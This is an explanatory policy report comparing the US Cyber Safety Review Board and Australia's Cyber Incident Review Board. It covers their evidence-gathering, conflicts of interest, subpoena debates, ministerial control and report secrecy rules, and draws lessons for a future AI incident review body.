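Microsoft promised to carry out every recommendation that applied to it. In the interview *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), Silvers said that Microsoft's chief executive had told staff to put security ahead of new products and would tie senior executives' pay partly to security milestones. A House committee questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about the findings. The report drew these responses quickly even though it had no legal force, but Silvers acknowledged that much of the promised work remained to be done.

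### How the board got its evidence

The board could write such a severe report mainly because Microsoft cooperated. The board's leaders thanked the company for its "full cooperation" and believed that it had answered every question as well as it could. But the board also had other sources, since the State Department had detected the attack and the FBI had investigated it. Microsoft's rivals showed what good practice looked like, and the NSA's head of cybersecurity sat on the board. Microsoft also sold email services to several of the agencies involved, which probably discouraged it from refusing to cooperate.

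Publicity gave the board some further influence. In September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post suggesting that the hackers probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, and in November it admitted the error to the board but left the post unchanged. When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. The board kept asking, and Microsoft corrected the post on 12 March 2024, about a week before the date on the board's report.

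A subpoena would have added little in this case, because Microsoft did not have the missing logs and companies can assert legal privilege against a subpoena too. It would have been more useful in the Lapsus$ review, where victims declined to take part. The board's leaders reached a similar conclusion and asked Congress for limited subpoena power as a last resort.

The severity of the Microsoft report may also have made the next company less willing to help. According to ProPublica, Smith warned that others might not cooperate as fully as Microsoft said it had. He had an interest in discouraging harsh reports, but the incentive he described is real, because a company that expects public criticism and has no government customers to lose could reasonably decide not to cooperate.

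### Recusals in the Microsoft review

Because members served part-time, conflicts of interest were unavoidable. Before each review, ethics lawyers at Homeland Security checked members' financial disclosures and employment. According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), members had to step aside if a review examined their employer's products or a competitor's, or if they had a financial interest in the matter.

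Google competes with Microsoft, so Adkins withdrew from the review. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike who now ran a policy organisation, replaced her as deputy chair. CISA counted four recusals, while ProPublica counted six: three private members, two officials from the Office of the National Cyber Director and one from the FBI. The counts may differ in how they treated the officials, since the Office and the FBI sent replacements. Homeland Security would not explain why the officials had stepped aside.

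Twelve members took part, enough for a quorum, which the charter set at just over half of the members who had not recused themselves. Smith still objected to having executives from Google and other competitors on the board. Because Adkins recused herself, much of this complaint does not apply to the vote. But Microsoft's rivals did influence the review as witnesses, because the board used their practices as its standard.

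The recusals also changed the balance of the panel, leaving eight federal officials and only four members from outside government. CISA, the FBI and the NSA each had a member on the panel and also briefed it as witnesses. CISA and the FBI had helped respond to the intrusion, so their officials were in effect reviewing their own agencies' work. Financial disclosure forms can reveal that a member owns Microsoft shares, but they reveal little about an official's loyalty to an agency. The board criticized Microsoft most severely, and the evidence supports that criticism. A case in which the government had performed badly would have been a harder test of the panel's independence.

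### SolarWinds, the review that never happened

The board was created in response to such a case. In a campaign discovered in December 2020, Russian state hackers broke into SolarWinds, whose software was used by thousands of companies and many federal agencies. They used malicious code and a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal information from the Treasury, the National Institutes of Health and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

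The executive order gave the board 90 days for its first review, which had to cover the attack that had led agencies to form a response group. That attack was SolarWinds. When the board began work in February 2022, Homeland Security assigned it Log4j instead. *Cyber Safety Review Board faces blowback for prioritizing Log4j over SolarWinds* (Higgins, 2022) reports that Silvers defended the choice that summer, saying that Log4j was fresh and had an extremely wide impact. He added that the White House had agreed. He later told ProPublica that government and industry had already studied SolarWinds closely, and that the board should review incidents from which it could still learn a lot.

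Silvers had a point. Log4j was an active danger, and a small volunteer board could add more by investigating what others had not. But there was more to learn about SolarWinds than he suggested. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had known about the flaw in its own product and had not fixed it, according to a whistleblower whom no earlier investigation had identified or interviewed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, had studied the attack without contacting Microsoft.

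Critics suspected that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. Senator Ron Wyden argued that a SolarWinds review would have forced the board to document serious negligence by the government, whose defences had failed to detect the attack. A Bloomberg journalist, Jeff Stone, made a similar argument in 2022. Neither produced direct evidence of that motive, but they had reason to worry, because CISA's director could choose incidents, appointed the members and paid for the staff, while CISA was responsible for protecting the civilian agencies that the hackers had entered.

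The episode also shows how little control outsiders had over which incidents the board reviewed. In a draft audit, the GAO concluded that the board had not met the order's requirement and recommended that Homeland Security direct it to review SolarWinds. The department objected that a new review would duplicate earlier work and that the 90-day deadline had been "unachievable". The second objection is weak, because the board took nearly 136 days to review Log4j without any penalty. The GAO nevertheless recorded the requirement as fully implemented in April 2024.

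The GAO accepted two other documents in place of the missing report. One was the board's Log4j review, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes. The other was a 2021 National Security Council review that the public cannot read, so security professionals could not learn from it. The GAO had not seen that review either, although its auditors had interviewed people who worked on it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected that a secret report could not replace a detailed public account.

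Wyden also suggested that proper oversight might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. Homeland Security replied that the two attacks were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have exposed the later weaknesses. The technical flaws did differ. But if the board had taken as long over SolarWinds as it did over Log4j, Microsoft would have had about ten months to act before the hackers struck. Retiring the 2016 key in that time would have been enough to stop them. A review might therefore have prevented the intrusion, but only if the board had asked about old keys or pushed Microsoft into a much wider security review, and Microsoft had then retired the key.

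By 2024 CISA had published the factors officials considered when choosing an incident to review. These included its severity, whether it had exposed wider weaknesses, whether others had already analysed it at length and whether a review was likely to improve security. A final factor covered anything else that made a review in the public interest, so almost any incident could qualify. In 2022 the board had advised against fixed thresholds so that senior officials would be free to choose. The NTSB must give Congress a yearly list of required investigations that have not taken place, but nobody had to do this for the board.

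### The dismissals and Salt Typhoon

In late 2024 the board began a fourth review, into the hacking of nine American telecommunications companies, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. US officials attributed the intrusions to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed group.

The Department of Homeland Security interrupted the inquiry in January 2025 when it dismissed the members of its advisory committees. Acting Secretary Benjamine Huffman gave the order in a memo on January 20, the day President Trump returned to office. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'* (2025) quotes the memo, which cited preventing waste and focusing on national security. Dismissing this board would have saved little, since its private members were unpaid. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that an unknown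 number of committee members had resigned before the memo.

In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), Bellovin, who had worked with two other Homeland Security committees, called the dismissals purely political and predicted that new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. There is little evidence that the administration was targeting the telecoms inquiry in particular. The memo applied to every advisory committee and did not name the board, as TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* noted, and it allowed members to reapply.

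Like the department's AI advisory board, the CSRB had no statute protecting it, and its charter let the Secretary close it at any time. Members' part-time status probably made the interruption worse, because once their appointments ended they had other full-time jobs and no standing to continue the inquiry.

The dismissals deprived the public of an independent account of how the hackers had entered nine phone companies. The FBI and the companies could keep investigating, but as Silvers had told Pell and colleagues, criminal and corporate inquiries serve narrower purposes. The board had compared Microsoft's defences with its rivals' in an earlier review. A similar comparison among phone companies might have shown which defences had worked, and few other bodies could have asked competitors for that information. The dismissals also broke up a group that had spent three years learning to conduct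 such reviews.

In February 2025 Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary of Homeland Security, told senators that the department would reconstitute the board "at the right time", according to Cybersecurity Dive. By the end of May it had not done so, and four Democratic senators wrote to Secretary Kristi Noem to demand the board's return, as the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025) records. The board's charter was due to expire on 21 September 2025 unless the Secretary renewed it. That month, CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* web page still listed the Microsoft review as the latest and had no report on Salt Typhoon.

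## The attempt to give the Cyber Safety Review Board a statute

Before the dismissals of January 2025, Congress could have given the Cyber Safety Review Board a firmer legal basis. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked for a statute in April 2023, and a Senate committee held a hearing on the board in January 2024, but Congress passed no law. The debate was largely about membership and subpoenas, and most of the arguments would also apply to an AI board.

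### The workshop on a "cyber NTSB"

The idea of an NTSB for computer security goes back at least to 1991, when a National Research Council report proposed a national repository of incident data. Researchers repeated the call for three decades. In spring 2021, after the SolarWinds attack revived interest, Harvard's Belfer Center held an online workshop with more than 70 experts to work out what such a board would need. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) reports the results. President Biden ordered the creation of the CSRB as the workshop was ending, so the final sessions turned to how the government should carry out his order.

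Participants disagreed about whether the industry needed a board. Some senior people from technology companies said they already knew why major incidents happened and how to prevent them. *Workshop Organization and Format*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's report, describes an exchange that suggests otherwise. One participant shared a peer-reviewed paper on the root causes of five incidents. Another, who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of the five, said the paper was wrong and that the facts of the case were not public.

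Much of this secrecy comes from the risk of lawsuits. A company that suffers a breach often hires investigators through a law firm so that it can claim legal privilege over their work. A court may still order the company to disclose the underlying facts, which gives it a reason not to investigate too closely. One participant argued that the people who made a mistake are often best placed to analyse it and don't need a government agency. Others replied that some organisations never do the analysis or treat it as a formality, and that the people involved may be biased.

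The report concluded that companies were unlikely to cooperate fully with a voluntary board and that a board would probably need subpoena power to succeed, according to an extract in OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity and Cyber Incidents*. This was an informed prediction, since no cyber board had yet tried to work without that power. Knake and colleagues also cautioned that their findings did not represent a consensus among the participants.

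### What Homeland Security asked for

The Cyber Safety Review Board's Log4j review, in which some organisations declined to cooperate, was the first test of the prediction, and a fairly mild one. The board attached a draft bill to its October 2022 self-assessment, and on 24 April 2023 members voted to send a proposal to Congress, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*.

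DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) kept the part-time membership, the cap of 20 members and the unpaid two-year terms for non-federal members. The Secretary of Homeland Security would appoint every member, and the numbers of federal and non-federal members could never differ by more than one. Seven departments and agencies would each have at least one seat. The Secretary would also have to assign permanent staff.

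Under the draft bill, members could open a review themselves by a two-thirds vote, which the executive order had not allowed. But while under the order the most serious incidents automatically triggered a review, the bill appeared to leave even those to the Secretary's judgement. The Secretary would also decide whether to publish all or only part of a report. A Secretary could therefore have lawfully avoided another SolarWinds inquiry unless the President ordered it or unless two-thirds of the members, all appointed by the Secretary, voted for it.

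The chair would have to ask for evidence before compelling it. If the response was inadequate, the chair could issue a subpoena with the approval of two-thirds of the federal members voting. The federal members would have to weigh whether they could get the evidence another way, whether the company had had enough time to respond, and whether a subpoena would disrupt law enforcement, intelligence work or diplomacy. Outside members could recommend a subpoena but could not join the deliberations or vote. The Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena.

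The bill exempted government bodies from subpoenas. In a case like SolarWinds, the board could have compelled the software companies to produce documents, but not the agencies whose defences had failed.

The bill gave companies a strong reason to provide evidence before the board subpoenaed it. Evidence that a company volunteered, even in reply to a request, would be exempt from freedom of information laws. Litigants could not use the submission in court, regulators could not punish the company on the basis of that evidence alone, and submitting it would not waive legal privilege. Subpoenaed evidence would have none of these guarantees, although the board could keep it confidential where the law allowed. The protection covered the submission rather than the facts in it, so a plaintiff could still demand the company's original logs.

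### The Senate hearing

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the subject on 17 January 2024, two months before the board finished its Microsoft report. All three witnesses supported having a board, but none wanted it exactly as DHS had drafted it (hearing transcript, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024).

Tarah Wheeler, a co-author of the Belfer report who ran a small security company, wanted a new agency. In *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board*, she called for a full-time, independent board with more than five staff, including technical specialists who could work alongside the organisation that had been attacked. It would have subpoena power but rarely use it. She told senators that if the NTSB worked like the CSRB, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive would be investigating plane crashes. She firmly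 opposed giving the existing board subpoena power. Subpoenas from its industry members could look anti-competitive, and subpoenas from its officials could look like an indirect way to regulate.

Trey Herr, who directed the Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative, thought some conflicts of interest were unavoidable. He said a board with no links to the people who designed, certified, sold or bought the systems that failed would know too little about those systems to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes of similar expertise for anyone who had to step aside. In written testimony, Herr (2024) also supported giving the board subpoena power like the NTSB's.

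John Miller spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, whose 80 member companies included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In written testimony, Miller (2024) reported that these companies disagreed about who should sit on the board. Some saw great value in appointing working practitioners, because security companies see attacks unfold across many customers' networks. Others worried that competitors of a company under review would be biased, or would appear to be. Miller asked for published criteria for choosing board members and incidents, and for clear recusal rules. He wanted a company under review to know in advance which board members would take part, and to be able to request that one step aside.

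### Current knowledge and divided loyalties

One argument for part-time members is that senior people with up-to-date knowledge may agree to serve part-time but refuse to leave their jobs. However, these members tend to have to recuse themselves from the reviews where their knowledge is most relevant. Google's security executive, for example, had to sit out the Microsoft review. The board learned about Google's safeguards by questioning the company as a witness, which a full-time board could also have done.

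Witnesses are less help in deciding which answers to doubt. A board needs its own people for that, who know how the technology works now, though they could be staff rather than voting members. This matters more in AI than in aviation because an engineer who left a frontier developer two years ago may know little about how it trains or monitors its current models. Even a full-time board would need to keep recruiting specialists and hiring outside experts for particular cases.

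Wheeler blamed the part-time arrangement for shallow reports. She thought the board chose uncontroversial subjects with well-known fixes, and that its first two reviews amounted to telling people to install updates and use better login checks. The Microsoft report weakens her argument, because a part-time board approved it that March and it was both detailed and severe. The board was limited more in how many reviews it could complete, and it finished three in about two years. More staff would have eased that limit without changing the membership, and Herr asked for them too.

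Extra staff would not resolve members' divided loyalties. Wheeler told the committee that it was hard to imagine an independent board when every member also had responsibilities to another organisation. This applies to officials as much as to executives. The DHS bill barred outside members from any matter in which their employer had a financial interest, but it had no equivalent rule for officials whose agency the board was reviewing. The Secretary would have had to devise a system for handling such conflicts.

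On balance, the evidence favours having full-time members vote on which cases to open and what the report concludes. Serving practitioners can contribute most of what they know as witnesses or advisers.

### Would subpoenas produce better evidence?

Wheeler argued from her own experience that the board should be able to compel companies to provide information. A lawyer had once told her to "shut up" while she was trying to contain an incident. She believed the real answers were usually about three layers deeper than what companies were giving the board, although she had not seen the board's evidence.

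The board's chair, Robert Silvers, expected to use subpoenas only in rare cases. He told The Record that the NTSB "almost never uses" its own because companies cooperate. The NTSB's experience is weaker evidence for AI, because airlines and aircraft makers have other reasons to cooperate that AI developers lack, including a regulator that can ground their planes and the party system, which gives them a place in the investigation.

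Miller called subpoena power premature because a 2022 law already required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, which could subpoena those that failed to comply. CISA was still writing the rules, and he thought Congress should wait to see what information they would produce. Herr replied that such reports were like the labels on folders, while the board needed the contents. Herr had the better argument, because a notice that hackers have entered a network seldom explains why engineers left an old key active.

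Miller also warned that subpoenas would damage CISA's relationship with the companies that voluntarily share information with it. The concern is reasonable, but it is mainly an argument for moving the board out of CISA.

A company that fears a subpoena may put its lawyers in charge of every conversation. *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, which Wheeler and Adam Shostack wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that firms already commonly invoke attorney-client privilege as soon as they discover an incident. Giving material to the board could weaken that privilege in a later lawsuit, so a company might hold back even if it did not object to the inquiry itself.

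The DHS bill included an arrangement that Herr called clever. A company that cooperated would keep its privilege and gain protection from lawsuits and regulators. One that refused could lose the protection and still have to produce the documents, so cooperation would have been the cautious choice for most company lawyers.

But the arrangement could penalise engineers for their employer's decision. If a company refused to cooperate and the board then subpoenaed one of its engineers, the engineer would testify without the protections. The engineer could volunteer independently, but that might breach a confidentiality agreement. Miller's members wanted the same protection for all evidence, however the board obtained it. Protecting subpoenaed documents would go too far, because a company could stall for months and still be protected. But the members were right about testimony, and an AI board's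 statute could protect what engineers say whether they volunteer or are subpoenaed.

None of the witnesses cited an investigation in which subpoena power had made companies less candid, so the case against subpoenas rested on what companies might do. Some organisations, however, had already declined to answer the CSRB's questions.

### Should competitors see compelled evidence?

Under the DHS bill, outside members could not vote on a subpoena, but nothing in the subpoena provisions stopped them from reading the material it produced. Miller argued that excluding them from the vote was not enough because, with people from the private sector in half the seats, the board would still look like a way for companies to force their rivals to hand over files. Wheeler and Shostack, who supported a stronger board, had raised the same fear in their Council on Foreign Relations article.

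The bill relied on recusal to prevent this. Members could not take part in a matter in which their employer had a financial interest, they had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the federal law against leaking trade secrets would apply to them. CISA's existing recusal rules also covered competitors, but the bill did not mention competitors, so whether members had to recuse themselves from matters involving one would have depended on how ethics lawyers read "financial interest".

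Non-disclosure agreements can stop a member from passing on a document, but a security executive who has read how a rival protects its keys will probably remember it when planning similar work. The risk is greater among frontier AI developers, where the evidence might include training methods or the results of unreleased safety tests. Employees of a competitor should not see such material, whether the board compelled it or the company volunteered it. They can still help by explaining general industry practice or by answering technical questions that investigators have stripped of confidential details.

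Some of Miller's members suggested ways to avoid the problem. One proposed that a panel of government agencies choose the incidents and a more mixed body review them. That would keep companies from targeting their rivals, but it would give agencies even more control over whether anyone examined their own failures. Others suggested using only federal employees for the reviews, perhaps under a small board of people with industry backgrounds, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. This resembles the NTSB and is similar to what Wheeler wanted.

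### The Atlantic Council's hybrid board

In February 2024 Herr and three colleagues published a fuller design, *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (Hamin and colleagues, 2024). Half the members would serve full time and half part time, all with equal votes. The President would appoint a full-time member as chair, who would break ties. The board would have subpoena power and a larger investigative staff, and could bring in outside experts as the NTSB does. It would publish its recusal rules, and members could recuse themselves from a single stage of a case, such as the vote to open it or the drafting of recommendations.

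Hamin and colleagues argued that this would always leave enough independent votes to take on a controversial case. That is true only if the full-time members vote together. On a board of ten, the five full-time members could open an inquiry even if all five part-time members opposed it, because the chair would break the tie. If one full-time member voted with the part-time members, the others would lose by six votes to four. Recusals would usually help, since most would come from the part-time half and leave the full-time members with a majority.

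Substitutes for recused members would be harder to find in AI, because someone with the same expertise as a member from one frontier developer is likely to work for another. The substitutes would have to be mainly academics, independent evaluators and people who had left the industry.

Hamin and colleagues also wanted published criteria for choosing incidents. The board would consider how much harm an incident had done, whether it exposed a gap in policy, how it related to earlier cases and whether the same failure could happen elsewhere. The board could then use those criteria to explain why it had declined a prominent case.

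The design would also require federal agencies to answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, as the Transportation Department must answer the NTSB's. The agencies would have to assess whether each recommendation was feasible and set out a plan of action. At the Senate committee's hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal had complained that many of the NTSB's excellent recommendations were still not acted on. Herr acknowledged that a cyber board had a harder task because its advice went to many companies and agencies rather than mainly to the FAA. The 90-day duty would not apply to companies, but the board would track whether they followed its advice.

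Herr's position on classified evidence changed within a month. Wheeler wanted the board to use only unclassified material, because readers could not properly judge an analysis that left out facts, and because requiring clearances would shrink an already small pool of experts. Herr agreed in testimony that the board should neither receive nor hold classified material. The February paper accepted that the board would sometimes need it, and proposed a classified report alongside a public one. The later position is more practical for an AI board. If intelligence agencies believed a foreign government had directed an attack by an AI model, investigators without clearances would have to accept that conclusion without seeing the evidence.

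The paper recommended leaving the board inside Homeland Security at first and seeking independence later, because setting up a new agency is difficult. That advice looks less sound now, since the department dismissed every member of the board less than a year later.

### Why Congress did not act

Congress did not officially explain its inaction, so the reasons have to be inferred. The most obvious is that supporters of a statute disagreed about what it should say. Wheeler thought the existing board should not have subpoena power until it became independent, Herr would have granted that power along with a new membership structure, and the industry's main trade group wanted to wait. The committee's chair, Gary Peters, closed the hearing by praising the board's potential and saying that there were "still some important issues" to address.

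Some members were also unsure that the board was necessary. Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 government bodies that already reviewed cyber incidents and asked what this one would add. *Rep. Swalwell quizzes CISA chief on subpoena power request* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the House cybersecurity subcommittee, had pressed CISA's director for details of the subpoena request soon after DHS released it. Waiting also seemed reasonable because CISA's incident-reporting rules were due that spring, according to Federal News Network's *Is the Cyber Safety Review Board working*.

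Republicans seem to have had little interest, and a bill would have needed their support to pass the House. Only one Republican, Josh Hawley, asked questions at the hearing. He spent his time on chatbots that had encouraged people to kill themselves, and on whether parents could sue the companies responsible.

The Microsoft report, which the board produced without subpoenas, may then have made the matter look less urgent.

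The DHS bill would have given the board only limited protection in January 2025. It would have required the department to have a board, so the Secretary could not have abolished it without Congress. But the Secretary would still have appointed every member, and the bill did not restrict dismissals or set a deadline for replacing anyone. A new Secretary could have dismissed every member during the Salt Typhoon inquiry and taken months to replace them.

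## Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board: selection and secrecy rules in law

Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board has a basis in statute, which the American CSRB never had. Part 5 of the Australian Parliament's *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024) established the board to look for the causes of serious cyber incidents and publish recommendations to government and industry. The Act also sets out who may propose an incident for review and which evidence the public may not see.

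Ferris, Brew and McGovern, in *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*, describe three large data breaches that preceded the law. In September 2022, hackers breached Optus, Australia's second-largest telecoms company, affecting about 10 million current and former customers. A month later, hackers stole 9.7 million customer records from the health insurer Medibank, and in March 2023 hackers stole about 14 million from the lender Latitude Financial. The federal police estimated that the three breaches together might have compromised the personal data of about half of Australians.

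### From referral to review

Under the Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Cyber Incident Review Board) Rules 2025*, the board must consider each incident referred to it and decide whether to hold a review. A referral must be in writing and come from the minister, the National Cyber Security Coordinator (the Home Affairs official who leads the government's response to major incidents), a person or organisation the incident affected, or a member of the board.

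The incident must meet at least one of three criteria:

- It seriously harmed Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, or could reasonably be expected to.
- It involved novel or complex methods, and understanding them would significantly improve the country's ability to prepare for or respond to similar incidents.
- It is of serious concern to the Australian people, or could reasonably be expected to be.

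These criteria suit AI incidents better than a threshold of harm would. An incident in which an AI model broke into a network by a new method could qualify even if it caused no damage. But the event must be a cyber security incident, which generally means unauthorised access to computers or interference with them, so a case in which a chatbot gave someone lethal medical advice would fall outside the board's mandate.

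The criteria rule out very little, since almost any prominent breach is of serious concern to the public. They also don't require the board to review anything. Although the relevant section is headed "Board must cause reviews to be conducted", its text provides only that the board "may" do so. When choosing among several incidents, the board must consider how severe and widespread they were, whether members and experts are available, and whether the experts have relevant skills. American officials considered whether an incident exposed a wider weakness and whether others had already studied it, but the Australian list includes neither factor.

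The board must announce a review as soon as practicable after deciding to hold one. The notice has to describe the incident, explain how it meets the legal requirements and give a proposed timetable. But the board doesn't have to publish the referrals it turns down or its reasons for rejecting them. If it avoided an embarrassing case, as critics suspected American officials of doing with SolarWinds, outsiders might never learn that anyone had asked for a review.

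A review can begin only after the incident and the immediate response have ended. The board must also wait if a review would prejudice a criminal investigation, a regulator's investigation that could lead to civil penalties, or court proceedings arising from either. The chair decides whether it would. This restriction is wider than the NTSB's, which applies only to suspected intentional crimes. The Act sets no limit on the delay, and investigations and lawsuits after a large breach can last for years, so a cautious chair could postpone a review until its lessons were out of date.

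The board may also abandon a review at any time. It must publish a notice within 28 days, and the Home Affairs department must give the reasons in its annual report.

### The minister's approval

No review can start until the minister has approved its terms of reference. These specify which standing members will take part, how many outside experts will assist them and what security clearance the members need. The minister must also approve any later change to the terms.

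The minister has no deadline for answering and does not have to give reasons for a refusal. The department's annual report must state how many times the minister refused during the year, but it need not identify the incidents. If the minister never replied, the figure might not include the case.

The requirement for ministerial approval was the most contested part of the bill. According to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security's *Evidence to the Committee*, the Social Cyber Institute warned that a minister could block a review or delay approval until the review was pointless. It wanted the minister to have no role in setting the terms of reference, or at most to be notified that a review had begun. DLC Legal wanted to limit the approval requirement to exceptional circumstances.

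The Law Council of Australia's *Cyber Security Legislative Package Responses to questions on notice* (2024) objected mainly to the minister's influence over which members take part in a case. The Law Council had suggested letting the chair choose them, or having the rules list what the minister must consider, such as members' independence and expertise.

The committee defended the approval requirement in its *Committee comments and recommendations*, arguing that an elected minister should be able to prevent a review from duplicating other inquiries and to check that nobody taking part has a conflict of interest. Both aims are reasonable, but neither requires a general veto. The Act already bars the board from prejudicing other investigations, and the rules deal separately with conflicts of interest.

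The committee recommended a legal duty for the minister to consult the board before approving terms of reference, but the Act as passed does not include one.

The veto matters most when the board reviews the government's own conduct. The Group of Eight, an association of research universities, pointed out that the board might have to review an incident in which the government had used its emergency powers to assist a company. The minister would then approve the scope of an inquiry into the minister's own department, which also supplies the board's staff. Those staff remain public servants, although they follow the board's directions while they work for it.

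### Members and their conflicts of interest

The board has a chair and two to six other standing members. The minister appoints all of them, full time or part time, for up to four years, and may reappoint them. Each must hold or be eligible for a security clearance at the "secret" level and have relevant qualifications or experience, for example in cyber security, law, crisis response or critical infrastructure.

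The board can also set up an Expert Panel, a pool of part-time specialists who meet the same clearance requirement. For each review, the board appoints one or more of them to work with the chair and the chosen standing members. Panel members are paid only while working on a review.

The government first planned to fill the standing seats with public servants and to limit people from industry to the Expert Panel. Home Affairs officials told the committee that they had drawn this lesson from the American board, whose industry members often had conflicts of interest. With a pool of experts, they could choose people who had no stake in the case. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, argued that firms like itself should have standing seats because they see attacks every day. The committee recommended dropping the statement that standing members would be public servants, so that the government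 could consider people from outside the public service.

In *Cyber Incident Review Board Established*, Tony Burke announced seven members, all from business or academia. The chair is Narelle Devine, who heads information security worldwide at Telstra, Optus's main rival. The others are Debi Ashenden of the University of New South Wales, Valeska Bloch of the law firm Allens, and security executives from Boeing Australia, the broadband company NBN Co, the logistics company Toll Group and the electricity distributor SA Power Networks.

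This membership brings back the problem that Home Affairs had hoped to avoid. A member with a financial or other interest in a case must disclose that interest and stay out of the board's discussions and decisions on the case, unless the other members decide otherwise. They must record any exception in the minutes, but the rules don't require them to publish the minutes. The rules also set no quorum, so recusals could leave a decision to very few members.

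A conflict involving the chair would be harder to handle. By law the chair sits on every review panel, signs demands for documents and decides what to remove from the public report. If Optus suffered another breach, Devine, the chair, would probably have to step aside, and the minister could appoint another standing member as acting chair. But the recusal rule covers the board's decisions and does not expressly cover those the chair makes alone. An AI board that gave its chair similar powers would need a recusal rule that expressly covers both.

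The Act gives the board "complete discretion" in its work and bars anyone from directing it, subject to exceptions such as the approval of terms of reference. Members also have some protection from dismissal. The rules allow the minister to remove them for misbehaviour, incapacity, bankruptcy, repeated absence, failure to disclose interests or loss of eligibility, but not for disagreeing with the government.

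Another ground is paid work that, in the minister's opinion, could conflict with a member's duties. All seven members had other employers when they joined, so a minister who disliked a report might be able to use this ground against almost any of them. The minister sets the list of grounds in the rules, not the Act. To change the list, the minister would have to publish a draft and allow at least 28 days for comments, and Parliament could then strike the change down.

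### A limited power to demand documents

The chair may ask any company, person or government body for information, and they are free to decline. The chair can compel an answer only under narrow conditions:

- The board must reasonably believe that the recipient was involved in the incident and has a relevant document.
- The chair must already have asked for the document.
- The recipient cannot be a federal or state government body, or one of its officials.

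The chair then sends a written notice that gives the recipient at least 14 days to comply. The government pays reasonable compensation for the cost of making copies.

The Internet Association of Australia wanted the law to list factors that the board must weigh before using its power to compel documents. That power is already much weaker than the NTSB's, because it covers only documents and the board cannot make an engineer testify. The board can ask competitors how they protect their own systems, but it can't compel them to hand over documents, because they were not involved in the incident. The CSRB relied heavily on comparisons with competitors when it judged Microsoft.

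Refusing a notice carries a penalty of up to 60 penalty units. That was about A$20,000 when the Act passed, and a court can impose up to five times as much on a company. The Act also excludes the general rule that would add a new penalty for each day of delay. A frontier developer could easily afford the penalty. An injunction is the stronger sanction because it lets a court order the company to comply. The secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, or an official the secretary appoints, would seek the penalty or the injunction, so the board depends on the department to enforce its demands.

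The company faces no penalty for withholding the document if handing it over could harm national security, an intelligence agency's capabilities, a criminal or civil penalty case, or the administration of justice. The company can rely on these exceptions without first producing evidence that one applies.

The Act applies outside Australia, so the board could in principle send a notice to an American AI developer. Enforcing the notice against a company with few assets in Australia would be harder.

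### How far the law protects evidence

The Act protects information in the same way whether a company volunteered it, produced it under a notice or included it in comments on a draft report. Neither the board nor any agency that receives the information may use it to pursue the company for a civil or regulatory breach. It is inadmissible as evidence against the company in almost every kind of court or tribunal case, including criminal prosecutions and negligence claims. The exceptions include prosecutions for giving the board false information, penalties for refusing a notice, coroners' inquiries and royal commissions.

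The American bill of 2023 would have protected only what companies volunteered. Australia's simpler approach also protects what they hand over under a notice, so their lawyers have less reason to obstruct the board after one arrives. But it also removes a reason to cooperate early, because a company can ignore the chair's request and wait for the notice without losing protection.

The protection also does not give the company immunity. Regulators and plaintiffs can still obtain the original documents from the company by other legal means. Police may use information from the board to investigate a crime, but would need to gather their own evidence for the trial. The Law Council thought uncertainty about this indirect use would probably undermine both voluntary and compulsory disclosure.

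The Act provides that giving information to the board does not affect a company's claim to legal privilege over it. The Business Council of Australia still worried that privilege might be lost if the government passed the information on to others, and it asked for an explicit guarantee, according to Ferris and colleagues.

Employees have less protection than their employers. The bar on evidence protects only whoever supplied the information, so if a company hands over an engineer's messages, the Act doesn't stop a court from admitting them against the engineer. Engineers who answer the board's request themselves are covered. The chair can also issue a certificate, but is not required to, that excuses a witness in a review from answering questions about the matter in court, except at a coroner's inquiry.

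### The public report and the protected report

The board first writes a draft report with its preliminary findings and a summary of the evidence for them. It must give the draft to the minister and may show all or part of it to companies and agencies. They can comment on it or help the board identify sensitive material. The board must consider their comments but need not accept them. A company that discloses the draft without permission faces the same maximum penalty as one that refuses to comply with a notice.

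The board must then publish a final report. This improves on the American arrangements, under which the government could keep a whole report secret. The final report cannot apportion blame, name individuals without their consent or provide the means to determine liability. However, the Act lets the board include information that may lead readers to infer blame. The board could therefore report that a company ignored six warnings, as long as it did not say the company was at fault. This partly answers the Lawfare commentary's objection to the no-blame rule.

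The chair must remove eight kinds of information from the published version:

- information that could harm Australia's security, defence or international relations
- information that would damage relations between the federal government and a state or territory
- anything that could expose a confidential source in criminal law enforcement
- information that could endanger someone's life or physical safety
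- information that would prejudice a fair trial or the impartial resolution of a case
- information whose disclosure is against the law
- confidential or commercially sensitive information, if disclosing it would be unreasonable
- personal information about anyone who has not consented

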